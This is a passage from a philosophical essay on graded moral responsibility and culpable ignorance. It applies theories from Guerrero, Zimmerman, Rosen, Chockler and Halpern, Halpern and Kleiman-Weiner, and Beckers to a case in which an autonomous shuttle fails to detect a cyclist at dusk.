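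Opportunity may not account for everything people think about ignorance. Brink developed the theory further in *Fair Opportunity and Responsibility* (2021), and Husak (2025) objects in *Is Fair Opportunity a Comprehensive Theory of Responsibility?* that it fails to account for the moral relevance of not knowing that one is doing wrong. Brink and Nelkin base responsibility on the capacities people have, whether or not they use them, and with good reason, since otherwise weak-willed wrongdoers would have an excuse. But while the manager never read the report, another manager with the same capacities might have read it carefully and extended the shuttle's hours anyway. The first could easily have known what the second knew. If only capacity and opportunity mattered, they would be equally responsible, though most people would probably judge the second more harshly.

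### Partial excuses in the courts

Lawyers have argued for centuries about what to do with people who are only partly responsible. Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century English judge, recognised that insanity could be partial but denied that partial insanity excused anyone. His Scottish contemporary George Mackenzie thought that if the law spared people who were completely mad, it should punish others less in proportion to how much illness clouded their reason. In 1867 a Scottish judge invited a jury to convict a man of culpable homicide instead of murder, because the man's state of mind was an extenuating circumstance even though he was not insane. Many common-law countries now have a defence of diminished responsibility. England adopted it in 1957, but only for murder.

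In an American trial, the jury generally chooses between guilty and not guilty, and partial excuses are considered only at sentencing. The main exception is the defence of provocation. Brink and Nelkin find this arrangement unjust. Some sentences are mandatory, so the judge cannot reduce them, and other reductions are largely at the judge's discretion. They argue that if a complete lack of competence affects guilt, a partial lack should too, since it is the same factor to a lesser degree. They favour a third verdict, guilty but partially responsible. *Partial Responsibility and Excuse* (2018) compares the American system, which has a comparatively low threshold for responsibility, with the three-way system in some European countries, and cites William Blackstone's belief that punishing too much is worse than punishing too little. If Blackstone is right, a low threshold without partial excuses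 is hard to defend, because people who barely reach it may face the full penalty.

A third verdict would replace one cutoff with two, so some nearly identical defendants would still get different verdicts. But less would depend on which side of a cutoff a defendant fell, which is an improvement if responsibility is continuous. Brink and Nelkin accept that there may be practical reasons against having many more verdicts than three.

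### What a person could have done, and what moved them

Michael Moore, a philosopher of law, also holds that responsibility comes in degrees. In his book *Mechanical Choices* he measures it by what people would have done if their desires or intentions had been stronger. On his view, people who do what they most want to do are fully responsible. Doubts arise only about people who fail to do it, such as a dieter who most wants to keep to his diet and eats the cake anyway. Moore asks how much stronger the dieter's desire would have had to be for him to choose differently, and how much "stickier" (more resistant to second thoughts) an intention to refuse would have had to be for him to act on it. The dieter is highly responsible if a small change would have been enough, and less responsible the larger the change needed. Moore accepts that on this view there is no natural point at which "won't"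 becomes "can't", so any line the law may need has to be partly stipulated.

Kaiserman objects with a kind of example that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt made famous in 1969. In the example, a neuroscientist monitors the dieter's brain and will make him choose the cake if she detects a strong desire to refuse it. No such desire appears, so she does nothing. With her there, he would have chosen the cake however strongly he had wanted to refuse it, so on Moore's measure he should have little or no responsibility. Yet he ate it for exactly the reasons he would have had without her. In a reversed example, a man eats cake because of a serious compulsion, while a neuroscientist stands ready to cure him as soon as he strongly wants to stop. Her presence means that a stronger desire would have changed his choice, but it does not make him any more responsible for the compulsive choice he made.

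Moore considers the reply that we should look only at people's intrinsic features, which leaves the neuroscientist out. Kaiserman answers with a case in which the back-up is inside the person. A dieter has a latent compulsive disorder that plays no part in his eating a cake but would have taken over if he had badly wanted to refuse it. He still seems fully responsible, though he would have eaten the cake no matter how much he wanted not to.

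Coates and Swenson have a better reply, because they anticipate the problem and build the answer into their idea of closeness. They describe two people who commit murder through identical chains of causes, one of whom has a neuroscientist standing by. When we compare worlds, they say, we should ignore anything causally isolated from what the person did. The same rule seems to deal with the latent disorder, but it requires us to know what actually caused an action before we can say how close the relevant worlds are. Kaiserman thinks replies of this kind presuppose the same causal facts on which his side thinks responsibility depends.

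Kaiserman proposes measuring those causal facts directly. On his view, an action is free to the extent that the person was sensitive, in acting, to reasons for or against it. This sensitivity depends on how much the reasons to act, together with the absence of reasons not to, contributed to causing the action. The part about absent reasons comes from the philosopher Carolina Sartorio. Suppose Alan and Betty both eat a slice of cake because they want it. Alan would have stopped if somebody had poisoned it, but Betty would have eaten it anyway, because she has a pathological inability to connect her reasons about food with her other reasons. The absence of poison is therefore among the causes of Alan's action but not of Betty's, so Alan is more responsible. The measure also applies to good conduct. A child who resists a marshmallow partly because she will get two later, and partly because nothing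 happened to distract her, deserves only part of the credit.

The Frankfurt-style examples are a serious problem for Moore and a smaller one for Coates and Swenson. Kaiserman acknowledges a different difficulty for his own view. The child's degree of responsibility depends on whether we count a quiet room as one of the causes of her restraint or merely as a background condition, so we have to decide which it was.

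Kaiserman also separates responsibility for an action from responsibility for its outcome, which matters more for the shuttle case. He is inclined to assess people's reasons as they appear in light of their own evidence and values, so people can be fully responsible for an action even if they are badly mistaken about the facts. The manager may be fully responsible for extending the shuttle's hours, but the manager's degree of responsibility for the cyclist's injuries also depends on the causal and epistemic dimensions. Kaiserman says little about the epistemic dimension, but he writes that it is arguably enough that people knew, or should have known, that they were creating a sufficiently large risk of that kind of outcome. "Sufficiently large" suggests a threshold, although Kaiserman thinks responsibility is graded.

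### Do the two camps disagree about responsibility itself?

Coates and Swenson note that Fischer and Ravizza apply degrees to blameworthiness but not to responsibility. Coates and Swenson take the hybrid reading and apply degrees to both. On either view, the friends Marcia and Thomas both pass the minimum, and Thomas deserves more blame. The views differ in this case only on whether Thomas is also more responsible, and to that extent the disagreement is about whether to apply degrees to the word "responsible" as well as "blameworthy".

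Some of the degrees probably belong to responsibility and others only to praise and blame. A lack of sensitivity to reasons can reduce both the blame someone deserves for doing wrong and the credit they deserve for doing right, as with the child and the marshmallow. The simplest explanation for both reductions is a lower degree of responsibility, because responsibility is what praise and blame have in common. Difficulty can lower blame but raise praise, which suggests that it affects them without changing the degree of responsibility.

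The choice also affects what else people owe after an accident. If responsibility is all-or-nothing and makes it fitting to demand an answer, everyone above the minimum has to answer for what happened, however little blame they deserve. That is plausible for a public inquiry, which may need to question a minor participant as thoroughly as a major one. It is less plausible for duties to apologise or make amends, which we might expect to be stronger for people who were more responsible.

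The deeper disagreement is about people who fall below the minimum. Coates and Swenson hold that they are not responsible to any degree. Kaiserman sets no minimum above zero, so a person is at least slightly responsible for an action if reasons contributed to it at all. Moore holds that any such minimum is partly a stipulation. The practical difference depends on how high the minimum is. Fischer and Ravizza require very little reactivity, which makes the hybrid reading almost a graded one, and an agoraphobic who would go out only to save her life is slightly responsible for staying at home. Brink and Nelkin's higher minimum may excuse her altogether, though they describe such a person as not responsible "or at least not fully responsible".

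All of this concerns capacities, and none of these philosophers says where the minimum for knowledge should be. One possibility is that people reach it when they know, or could reasonably have learned, that what they are doing carries some danger of the relevant kind. Their responsibility would then rise with how much they knew and how easily they could have found out more. On this version of the hybrid reading, the manager is clearly above the minimum, because the report listed a low-light limitation, and the supervisor is probably below it. The engineer knew precisely what the danger was but had a false belief about when it would arise, and could have asked whether the shuttle's hours might change. The engineer can therefore be partly responsible, but less responsible than someone who knew the figures and sent the shuttle out at dusk. The manager had only a vague warning but chose not to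 follow it up, and we would have to weigh that against the engineer's precise knowledge and false belief to say which of them is more responsible.

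## When does partial understanding reduce blame, and when does it increase it?

It is hard to say whether the engineer or the manager understood more about the shuttle, because there are several ways to partly understand a machine.

### What can be partial

Someone may know only some of the ways a machine can fail. An engineer who has tested a shuttle on cyclists may not know how it reacts to a child chasing a ball. Someone may also know how likely a failure is, with precision ranging from "sometimes" to 1 in 50, but not know why it happens. They need to know the cause to predict what will happen in conditions that nobody has tested. If the shuttle misses cyclists at dusk because low sun shines into its camera, it should do better on a cloudy evening. But if it misses them because dark clothes don't stand out against a dark road, clouds may make things worse.

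What a person does not know can also be easy or hard to find out. This is not strictly part of what they understand, but it matters to the tracing condition, which requires only that a person be in a position to understand. There is no obvious way to combine these factors into a single measure of understanding. The engineer had the better figures, but the manager could more easily have found the missing information, so neither simply understood more than the other.

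People also differ in whether they notice that they don't know something. Guerrero (2007), in *Don't Know, Don't Kill*, separates three ways of being ignorant of a fact. A person may never have thought about the question, may have reached a false belief about it, or may have thought about it and not know what to believe. Someone who goes ahead is knowingly taking a chance only in the last case. In the shuttle case, we don't know whether the manager never wondered if a low-light limitation affected cyclists, assumed that it didn't, or wondered and extended the hours without finding out.

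Understanding can also be partial because it rests on poor evidence, though this may not reduce blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Gideon Rosen's example of Dorfman, who buys arsenic from a chemist notorious for selling sugar to would-be poisoners. This time the arsenic is real, and Dorfman kills his wife with it. He had no good reason to trust the chemist, so he did not strictly know that he was poisoning her, but he seems just as blameworthy as if he had known. Partly for this reason, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, philosophers tend to analyse awareness and foresight as true belief rather than knowledge. A manager who correctly concluded from office gossip that the shuttle fails to detect cyclists could not use the weakness of that evidence as an excuse.

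### Ignorance as an excuse

The simplest view is that the less people understood, the less we can blame them. This works well for people who did what they could to understand. Guerrero imagines a president who wants only to do what is right. Before signing a law, she consults economists, lawyers, scientists and moral experts, and deliberates for as long as she can. The law does more harm than a veto would have, for complicated reasons none of the experts could have anticipated. She acted wrongly, in the sense that another choice would have been better, but she is not to blame.

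Porter gives a similar case with a machine. A care home uses robots to help its residents stand up, and gerontologists and physical therapists have helped make sure the robots are safe. A resident called Tom tells his robot what he wants in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside. The combination makes the robot pull too hard, and it wrenches his shoulders and wrists. Nobody foresaw this, and arguably nobody was negligent in failing to foresee it.

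Ignorance excuses only if it made a difference. Guerrero distinguishes between acting *from* ignorance, where the person would have acted differently had they known, and merely acting *in* ignorance, where they would have done the same thing anyway. If the manager would have extended the shuttle's hours even after reading about the 1 in 50, not having read about it doesn't excuse them. The manager may have been indifferent as well as ignorant. It can be hard to establish what a person would have done with information they never had, though it helps to know how they treated warnings they did read.

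The excuse model works less well for people whose ignorance is their own fault. In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) proposes a formal definition under which people are responsible for an outcome only if they believe they could have avoided that responsibility by acting differently. Beckers represents these beliefs as the probabilities a person assigns before acting. How the person arrived at those probabilities makes no difference under this definition. A supervisor who saw no chance of the shuttle failing to detect a cyclist would therefore not meet the condition, even if they were that confident only because they had slept through the training session.

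Guerrero describes a dogsitter who has read Descartes and believes that dogs are machines that cannot feel pain. He routinely pushes a heavy wheelbarrow over a sleeping dog's tail because the other route is slightly longer, and each time the dog appears to be in great pain. He could learn that dogs do feel pain from the magazines on his coffee table or by phoning a friend who studied animal psychology. He has considered checking, but hasn't bothered. He would go the other way if he believed that the dog was suffering, so he does act from ignorance, but few of us would excuse him.

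### Blame for becoming or staying ignorant

On the culpable-ignorance model, blame depends on how the ignorance arose. *In Defense of Moderation* (Goodrich 2023) describes a lifeguard, Anne, who pulls a drowning infant from a pool and performs standard resuscitation. The infant dies, but would have survived if Anne had used the procedure for infants. She did not know that procedure because she had slipped out of her training for ten minutes to smoke, aware that she might miss something important.

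Smith (1983) calls an earlier failure like Anne's a "benighting act" and asks whether the person is also to blame for the later wrong. On what she calls the conservative position, culpable ignorance is no excuse for the later act. On the moderate position it is a partial excuse, and on the liberal position a full one. Liberals still blame Anne for leaving the training session, but not for the failed rescue.

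Liberals argue that blame requires a bad motive behind the act, and at the poolside Anne wanted only to save the child. Moderates could reply that her earlier motives somehow carry over to the rescue, but Goodrich thinks this only restates their intuition. He proposes instead that doing wrong is enough to make a person blameworthy unless an excuse gets in the way, much as striking a match lights it unless the match is damp. On this view, we don't need bad motives to explain why Anne is to blame. Good motives can explain why someone is excused, but we can look beyond the wrongful act when judging whether an excuse is acceptable. Goodrich claims only that the moderate position is consistent, not that liberals must accept this theory.

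The shuttle manager's benighting act was leaving the report unread. A liberal would blame the manager for that whether or not anyone was hurt. A conservative would judge the decision to extend the hours as if the manager had known what the report contained, and a moderate would judge it somewhat less harshly. The liberal argument is weaker here than in Anne's case. Anne's cigarette break was over long before the rescue, and her motives had changed completely. The manager was still neglecting the report while deciding on the new hours, so blame for that decision need not rest on a past motive.

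How much people ought to find out depends on what they intend to do. Guerrero compares Jack, who is counting the town's residents and wants to know whether anyone lives in an abandoned house, with Jill, who is about to demolish it. Jack need only knock, look in and shout a few times, but Jill may have to check every room, perhaps twice. Someone planning a party in the neighbourhood need not think about the house at all. If Jill checks only as much as Jack does, and both wrongly believe the house is empty, they have the same evidence but only Jill is to blame for her ignorance.

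Likewise, the manager had to read the shuttle's report properly, but someone who wanted it only to write a brochure could have skimmed it. Guerrero thinks this duty applies even to people who haven't noticed how serious their plans are. But it has limits. He imagines a man whose kitchen light has two switches, one of which, by some obscure route, gives two people in New York heart attacks. Nobody could expect the man to investigate his light switch. Nelkin's point that difficulty reduces blame for failing presumably also applies to finding things out.

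### The regress argument

If blame for an act done in ignorance depends on blame for the ignorance, we need to know what makes people blameworthy for being ignorant. In *Moral Responsibility and Ignorance* (1997), Zimmerman approaches the question through the case of Perry, who accidentally injures Doris while trying to save her from a wrecked car. He concludes that people are to blame far less often than we suppose. Rosen reached a similar conclusion by a similar argument, which he had sketched in his notes *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance* (1999). The sceptic in those notes can accept that much of what we do is wrong, but doubts that we are to blame for it.

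Since the manager didn't know that extending the hours was wrong, the argument implies that the manager is to blame only if that ignorance was itself blameworthy. Zimmerman and Rosen hold that we can't decide at will what to believe, so the ignorance is blameworthy only if the manager is to blame for an earlier act or omission that led to it, such as not reading the report. The same test applies to that omission. If the manager thought that reading such reports was the engineers' job, we have to ask where that further ignorance came from. Perhaps the manager had missed a course on safety, in which case the next question is whether the manager knew at the time that missing it was wrong.

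The search can end in blame only at an act that the person did while knowing it was wrong, all things considered, which philosophers call clear-eyed akrasia. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of the argument, the person must also have been consciously aware that the act was wrong. Moral ignorance can excuse too, so someone brought up to believe that hurting women is acceptable is excused unless the belief results from something they did knowing it was wrong. Rosen holds that even a person who knows that an act is immoral acts from ignorance if they think self-interest sometimes matters more than morality.

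Few wrongs seem to have such a history. Zimmerman describes his own view as "pretty radical", according to a review of his later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. His view would be a threshold reading with an extremely high threshold. Neither a vague nor a fairly detailed awareness that the shuttle had trouble in low light would make the manager blameworthy unless the manager had at some point knowingly done wrong.

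### Replies to the regress

Rosen also claims that we are never justified in being confident that somebody acted akratically, so we should suspend judgment about blame altogether. FitzPatrick (2008), in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, thinks this is the weakest step. Rosen worries that other failings look much the same as akrasia. A person may know that something is wrong but lose confidence in that judgment when it is time to act. Eric Poehlman, who committed scientific fraud at the University of Vermont, told a court that altering data had come to seem right to him because people in his laboratory depended on grants for their salaries. If that was true, he was not acting against his judgment at the time.

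FitzPatrick answers with the example of his own weakness for Belgian chocolate ice cream. Given his cholesterol, he knows perfectly well while eating a third helping that he should not. Feeling guilty during an act is often good evidence that a person is acting against their own judgment, though it isn't proof, since people can feel guilty about things they don't believe are wrong. An accident investigator may have better evidence, such as a message from the manager admitting that the report ought to be read before the hours change. Robison (2017), in *Skepticism about Skepticism about Moral Responsibility*, also accepts for the sake of argument that blame requires akrasia, but objects that Rosen's reasoning depends on a much wider scepticism, which would affect praise as well.

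If these replies succeed, we can sometimes know that a person is to blame, but blame may still be rare. We can avoid that result only by rejecting part of the akrasia requirement.

One approach is to require less awareness for blame. Zimmerman argues that a belief must be consciously in mind to be part of a person's reasons, because nobody can deliberately act on or against a belief they aren't thinking about. His critics reply that beliefs can influence us without being in mind. Someone who goes to the park because they need a break may also be going because they believe that it is pleasant and that their friends go there, without thinking about either belief. In the same way, the manager could have believed that people should read safety reports before changing a service, and ignored this belief without thinking about it. The critics also point out that Zimmerman's requirement would let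 people escape blame by keeping their minds off the question, which is a version of the problem of staying ignorant on purpose.

People may also be to blame for an act without believing that it is wrong overall. Philip Robichaud argues that they can be to blame if they saw sufficient reason to act differently, even if they did not think the reason decisive. This makes a large difference to the manager, who might well have agreed that there was good reason to read the report without thinking it was the most important thing to do that day.

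FitzPatrick goes further and holds that people can be to blame for ignorance even if they never realised they were neglecting a duty. In his view, they are to blame if they could reasonably have been expected to do better, given their abilities and opportunities, and failed because of vices such as laziness, arrogance or incuriosity. His example is Mr Potter, a ruthless businessman who considers his methods aggressive but permissible. Neil Levy objects that Mr Potter cannot reasonably be expected to correct his views, because people can be expected to do only what makes sense from their own point of view, and from Mr Potter's point of view his critics are wrong.

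Levy's objection has some force against blaming people for their whole moral outlook, but much less against blaming the manager. The report's mention of a low-light limitation already gave the manager a reason to open it, since nearly anyone who runs a transport service cares whether its vehicles can see. The manager did not have to overcome a lifetime of false values to recognize that reason. The regress is therefore less threatening in ordinary cases of factual ignorance about machines, where people often know there is something to learn, than in the cases of moral ignorance that philosophers usually discuss.

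### Knowing that one does not know

Guerrero rejects the first step of the regress, the claim that people who act from ignorance are to blame only if they are to blame for being ignorant. His counterexample is Douglas, who is thinking of killing a pig for dinner. Douglas wonders whether pigs matter morally in a way that would make this wrong, and he makes a reasonable effort to find out but fails. He has plenty of other enjoyable food, but he kills the pig because he likes the taste of pork. If pigs do matter in this way, he has done wrong from ignorance, and his effort to find out makes that ignorance blameless. Guerrero thinks he is still to blame for killing the pig when he knew that he didn't know whether it was wrong.

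The principle behind this verdict, "Don't Know, Don't Kill", is that people are blameworthy for killing an organism if they know they don't know whether it has significant moral status, unless they believe something of substantial moral importance compels them to. Guerrero says his arguments also apply, with suitable changes, to ignorance of ordinary facts. One of his parallel principles forbids shooting into a place when you know you don't know whether anyone is there.

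Suppose the manager realised that nobody in the office knew whether the shuttle could detect cyclists at dusk. The report had been lost, and there was no way to test the shuttle in time. The manager made every reasonable inquiry, so the culpable-ignorance model gives no grounds for blame. On Guerrero's view, the manager should have left the hours as they were and is to blame for extending them, even if no cyclist was ever hurt. People can be blameworthy for taking a moral risk that turns out to be harmless, although nobody would then be responsible for an injury.

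Stated so strictly, the principle seems to forbid too much, since nobody knows for certain that their next car journey will not kill someone. Guerrero considers a weaker version that applies only to people who are less than about 80 per cent confident that their action is safe. This figure transfers badly to machines, because confidence about one encounter can be much higher than confidence about many. A manager who knew that the shuttle missed 1 in 50 cyclists at dusk would be 98 per cent confident that it would detect the next one. But the manager was deciding about a whole season of evenings, so that confidence was not enough. If the misses are independent, the chance of detecting all of the next 12 cyclists is about 78 per cent, and the chance of detecting all of the next 50 is only 36 per cent. By day, when the shuttle misses 1 in 5,000, the chance for the next 50 is still 99 per cent.

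It would be better to weigh the risk against the purpose. Guerrero discusses a version of his principle that does this with expected values. If there is a 50% chance that killing the pig does 100 points of harm, the killing would have to do more than 50 points of good. He does not favour this version, because people rarely have such precise figures. He asks instead whether the person believes there is decisive moral reason to act. An evening shuttle might take nurses to a hospital they could not otherwise reach, or it might only increase the company's revenue. Porter also makes blame depend on the purpose, and adds that people can be to blame for unforeseen harm if they were negligent or left moral values out of their assessment of the risk.

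More awkwardly, the principle may assign more blame to conscientious people. A manager who worries about cyclists and goes ahead anyway has violated it, while one who never thought about cyclists has not. Guerrero appeals here to the duty to inquire. Jill would have no excuse for demolishing the house without wondering whether it was empty, and neither would someone who puts a vehicle on the road without wondering what it can detect. A careless manager may therefore be as much to blame as a worried one, though for a different reason. Guerrero concedes that ignorance may still excuse people who don't know they are ignorant, if they are not to blame for it. So someone who knows that they don't understand may well be more to blame than someone who is confidently mistaken, but only if the second person had good reason to be confident.

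### Blame can rise, fall and rise again

Each of the following managers extends the shuttle's hours, and a cyclist is hurt. They differ in what they know.

- The first has a careful and apparently independent test report, which wrongly concludes that the shuttle detects cyclists equally well at all hours.
- The second knows that there is a low-light limitation, realises that it might affect cyclists, and does not ask.
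- The third has read an accurate report and knows that the shuttle misses cyclists at dusk only on unlit roads. This manager keeps it on well-lit streets, where it does as well as by day, but it misses a cyclist all the same.
- The fourth knows that the shuttle will miss 1 in 50 cyclists on its evening route and sends it out without any precautions.

The first manager deserves little or no blame, and the second deserves a good deal. The third understands much more than the second but deserves less blame, perhaps none, because they used that understanding to keep the risk low. Blame therefore rises and then falls as understanding increases from the first manager to the third. The fourth understands the danger about as well as the third but deserves the most blame of the four.

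This defeats only a crude version of the graded reading, in which blame always increases with understanding. The graded reading is about responsibility, and blameworthiness also depends on which duty a person breached. The third manager may be more responsible than the second for how the service turned out, in the sense of having made a better-informed choice about it, and still be less blameworthy because the choice was reasonable. Responsibility could then increase steadily with understanding even though blame does not.

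Defending the graded reading in this way risks making it impossible to refute, since any surprising verdict about blame could be attributed to a difference in duty. The reading needs to specify that the relevant understanding is of the danger that led to the injury. Knowing more about the shuttle's brakes would not make any of these managers more responsible for a missed cyclist. The dogsitter is a problem even for this version, because we blame him although he has little understanding of the dog's pain. To explain why, the graded reading also has to count what a person could easily have learned.

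Douglas's case is harder, because he does not know whether pigs matter morally and could not have found out. He does understand that killing the pig may be seriously wrong. The graded reading can explain Guerrero's verdict if it counts awareness of a possible harm as understanding. If it counts only settled facts, Douglas understands nothing relevant and should not be to blame. The tracing condition seems to allow the broader version, since clause (a) requires an understanding of the effects that a system's use may have. A manager who suspects that the shuttle cannot detect cyclists understands one of those possible effects, even without knowing how often it happens or why.

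How much the original manager is to blame therefore depends on facts that the shuttle case leaves open. If the manager suspected that the limitation affected cyclists, the decision to extend the hours was itself a blameworthy gamble. If the manager never thought about it, the manager is to blame for not reading the report, and the duty to read it was stronger because lives were at risk. Only a good reason to believe that the limitation was harmless would excuse the manager much, and it is hard to see how the manager could have had one without opening the report. The engineer had a better excuse because of what the company had said about the hours, but that excuse would be much weaker if the engineer had heard rumours of an evening service and kept quiet about the figures. The supervisor committed no benighting act, though the company did when it gave its false assurance.

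## How could degrees of control and understanding be turned into a degree of blame?

The engineer had precise figures but no say over the shuttle's hours, while the manager set the hours after only a vague warning. To compare how much blame they deserve, we need a way to combine what each knew with what each could do. Coates and Swenson argue that responsibility varies in degree above a minimum, but they compare people by the closeness of possible worlds, without assigning numbers. Several computer scientists and philosophers have proposed numerical formulas.

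### Counting what would have had to change

If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single voter could have changed the result, so on the simplest test of causation no voter caused it. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, use a more permissive test, on which a vote is a cause if the result would have depended on it had some of the other votes been different. They then count the differences. Let k be the smallest number of other changes that would have made a person's act decisive. The person's degree of responsibility for the outcome is

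1 / (k + 1)

or 0 if the act was not a cause at all. In a 6–5 election, each of the six winning votes is already decisive, so k is 0 and each of those voters has degree 1. In the 11–0 election, five of the others would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so each voter has degree 1/6.

Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of blame as their expected degree of responsibility, given what they believed before acting. We take every situation the person considered possible, work out their degree of responsibility in each, and average these degrees, weighted by how likely the person thought each situation was. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, who dies. One rifle has live bullets, the rest have blanks, and nobody knows which rifle is live. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the other nine have 0.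 But if each marksman thinks all ten rifles are equally likely to be the live one, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

Responsibility and blame can take opposite extreme values. A marksman who fired live bullets but was certain they were blanks has responsibility 1 and blame 0. The values are reversed if he fired blanks but was certain they were live. It would be odd to blame him in the second case for a death he did not cause, so this "degree of blame" is better understood as measuring how bad it was to pull the trigger, given what he believed.

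Chockler and Halpern also ask which beliefs should determine the degree of blame. In their example, a doctor gives a patient a drug that is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. If we use the doctor's beliefs when giving the drug, and the doctor had no idea of the danger, the degree of blame is 0. If we use the beliefs the doctor would have had after reading the medical literature and checking the patient's blood pressure, the degree of blame is high. We could also use the doctor's beliefs after the death. According to Chockler and Halpern, different legal theories have favoured each of the three.

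The counting rule does little to distinguish between the people in the shuttle case. There would have been no accident that evening if the manager had left the hours alone. Suppose the same is true if the engineer had told the manager the figures, or if the supervisor had stopped the shuttle. Then each of them was decisive, and all three have degree 1. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might be a better name for what they measure. They are also uneasy that the only voter in a 1–0 election gets the same degree as each of the hundred voters on the winning side of a 100–99 election.

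Chockler and Halpern suggest weighting people's actions to allow for unequal contributions. Suppose one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch and another dumps 100 pounds, and either load alone would have made it collapse. The original rule gives each of them 1/2, while the weighted rule gives 0.9 and 0.1. (In Chockler and Halpern's own version the porch can bear 999 pounds, so neither load would have been enough alone. By their definition each person should then have degree 1, not the 1/2 they report.) The weights in this example can be set in pounds, but it is hard to say how much weight to give the manager's decision compared with the engineer's silence.

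### Comparing what people did with what they could have done

Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out a person's intentions and alternatives, and say that moral questions need both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, bring in the alternatives. Let a be what the person did, a′ something else they could have done, and φ the bad outcome. The first step is to find how much more likely the outcome was, before the act, if the person did a:

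δ(a, a′, φ) = max(0, probability of φ given a − probability of φ given a′)

The second step reduces this number if the alternative would have been costly:

db(a, a′, φ) = δ(a, a′, φ) × [N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)] / N

Here c is the cost of an action, which may be effort, time, distress or danger. N is a number larger than the cost of any available action, and the larger N is, the less cost matters. The person's degree of blameworthiness for φ is the highest value of db across all the alternatives. If Bob could have saved Tom only by dying himself, δ is 1, but the cost of the alternative can bring Bob's blameworthiness close to 0.

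The alternative has to make a difference to the particular outcome. Suppose six people will die if no one pulls a lever. Pulling it would not help the first five, but it would reduce the sixth person's chance of dying to 0.2. Someone who leaves the lever alone has a degree of blameworthiness of 0 for each of the first five deaths and 0.8 for the sixth.

This formula works well for the four managers compared earlier, whose blame rose, fell and rose again as their understanding increased. Suppose the evening shuttle will meet 50 cyclists before anyone reviews its hours, it injures every cyclist it fails to detect, and cost is not a factor. Without an evening service, no cyclist would be hurt in the evening.

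- The first manager has a careful but mistaken report saying that the shuttle misses only 1 in 5,000 cyclists at any hour. The chance of at least one injury, as this manager sees it, is about 0.01.
- The second suspects a problem. If this manager thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the shuttle misses 1 in 50 cyclists at dusk, and otherwise expects 1 in 5,000, the result is about 0.17.
- The third knows about the problem and keeps the shuttle on well-lit streets, which brings the figure back to 0.01.
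- The fourth knows that the shuttle will miss 1 in 50 on its route and sends it out anyway. The figure is 0.64.

The formula produces this pattern without special adjustment because it depends on how likely each manager thought the harm was, not on how much they knew. A single score for understanding could not produce it, since the third and fourth managers understand the danger about equally well.

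The original manager never opened the report, so the result depends on which beliefs we put into the formula. If this manager assumed that the shuttle worked as well at dusk as by day, the formula gives 0.01 for the manager's actual beliefs. If the report contained the engineer's figures, it gives 0.64 for the beliefs the manager should have had. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use the second number here. They describe a doctor who was too lazy to read a warning about a drug, and they say we should judge him by the probabilities he would have had if he had read it. But they present this as a choice about what to put into the formula, so the formula does not determine how far culpable ignorance excuses. We have to decide that first, then enter the manager's actual beliefs if we think it is a full excuse, or the beliefs the manager should have had if we think it is no excuse.

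The value of N also makes a large difference. Suppose that refusing to extend the hours would have meant an exhausting fight with the company, to which we assign a cost of 10 units. The fourth manager's blameworthiness is then 0.57 if N is 100, but 0.11 if N is 12. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the size of the reduction is "somewhat subjective" and expect N to vary with the situation.

Their formula measures something somewhere between blameworthiness and responsibility in the ordinary sense. If an operator diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one, the formula gives the operator full blameworthiness for that death, although most people think the operator acted reasonably. They acknowledge that others might use the word "responsible" for this. But cost lowers their measure and raises their separate measure of praise, which fits blame better than responsibility, as Nelkin's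 point about difficulty suggests. To decide how much blame a person deserves, we would still have to ask whether the person had a good enough reason for taking the risk.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula also leaves out intention. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) discusses an assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss, but kills his target. He intended the death despite the poor odds. If his chance was 1 in 100, the formula gives him a degree of blame of 0.01, the same as the manager who relied on a careful report. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat intention as a separate part of moral responsibility and say it is unclear how to combine it with degree of blame. This matters less for the shuttle, since nobody wanted to hurt the cyclist.

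### When it would have happened anyway

In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2012) propose a condition called the avoidance potential, which is meant to make precise the idea that people are responsible only if we could reasonably demand that they act otherwise. As Beckers restates their account, people are responsible for an outcome if they caused it and believed they could have done something less likely to cause it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner instead ask whether the person could have made the outcome itself less likely. Beckers thinks each condition fails in some cases.

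Beckers's case against Braham and van Hees is a bomb with two switches, each controlled by a different assassin. Either switch is enough to set off the bomb. The second assassin thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the first will turn on his switch. The second turns on his own, which raises the chance of an explosion from 0.6 to 1, and he surely bears responsibility for it. But if both switches are on, the bomb explodes through a detonator that only the first switch controls, so the second assassin does not cause the explosion. If only the first switch is on, an extra detonator works because the second switch is off, so leaving it off would count as one of the causes. The second assassin's chance of causing the explosion is therefore 0.4 if he turns on his switch and 0.6 if he does not. Because turning it on lowered that chance, he is not responsible on Beckers's version of Braham and van Hees's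 account.

This objection depends on how one interprets the avoidance potential. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe it roughly as the probability that an action does not lead to the outcome, without mentioning causation. On that description, the second assassin clearly chose the worse action. The example is still a good argument against measuring responsibility only by the chance of being a cause.

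Beckers objects to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account by imagining an assassin who shoots someone he believes is certain to die anyway, because another assassin is about to shoot too. Given what he believes, his shot does not make the death more likely, so δ is 0. If both assassins think this way, neither is responsible on this account, which Beckers finds unacceptable.

Something similar could easily happen in a company. Suppose the manager knew that a director would extend the shuttle's hours if the manager refused. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula would then give the manager a degree of blame of 0, and "someone else would have done it" would be a complete excuse.

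Beckers combines the two conditions and gives priority to the probability of the outcome. People who caused an outcome are responsible for it if they could have made it less likely. They are also responsible if they could have made themselves less likely to cause it without making the outcome more likely. Those who fail this test have degree 0. For everyone else, he compares the action with the best available alternative, and the degree of responsibility is

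d = (increase in the probability of the outcome) + α × (increase in the probability of causing it)

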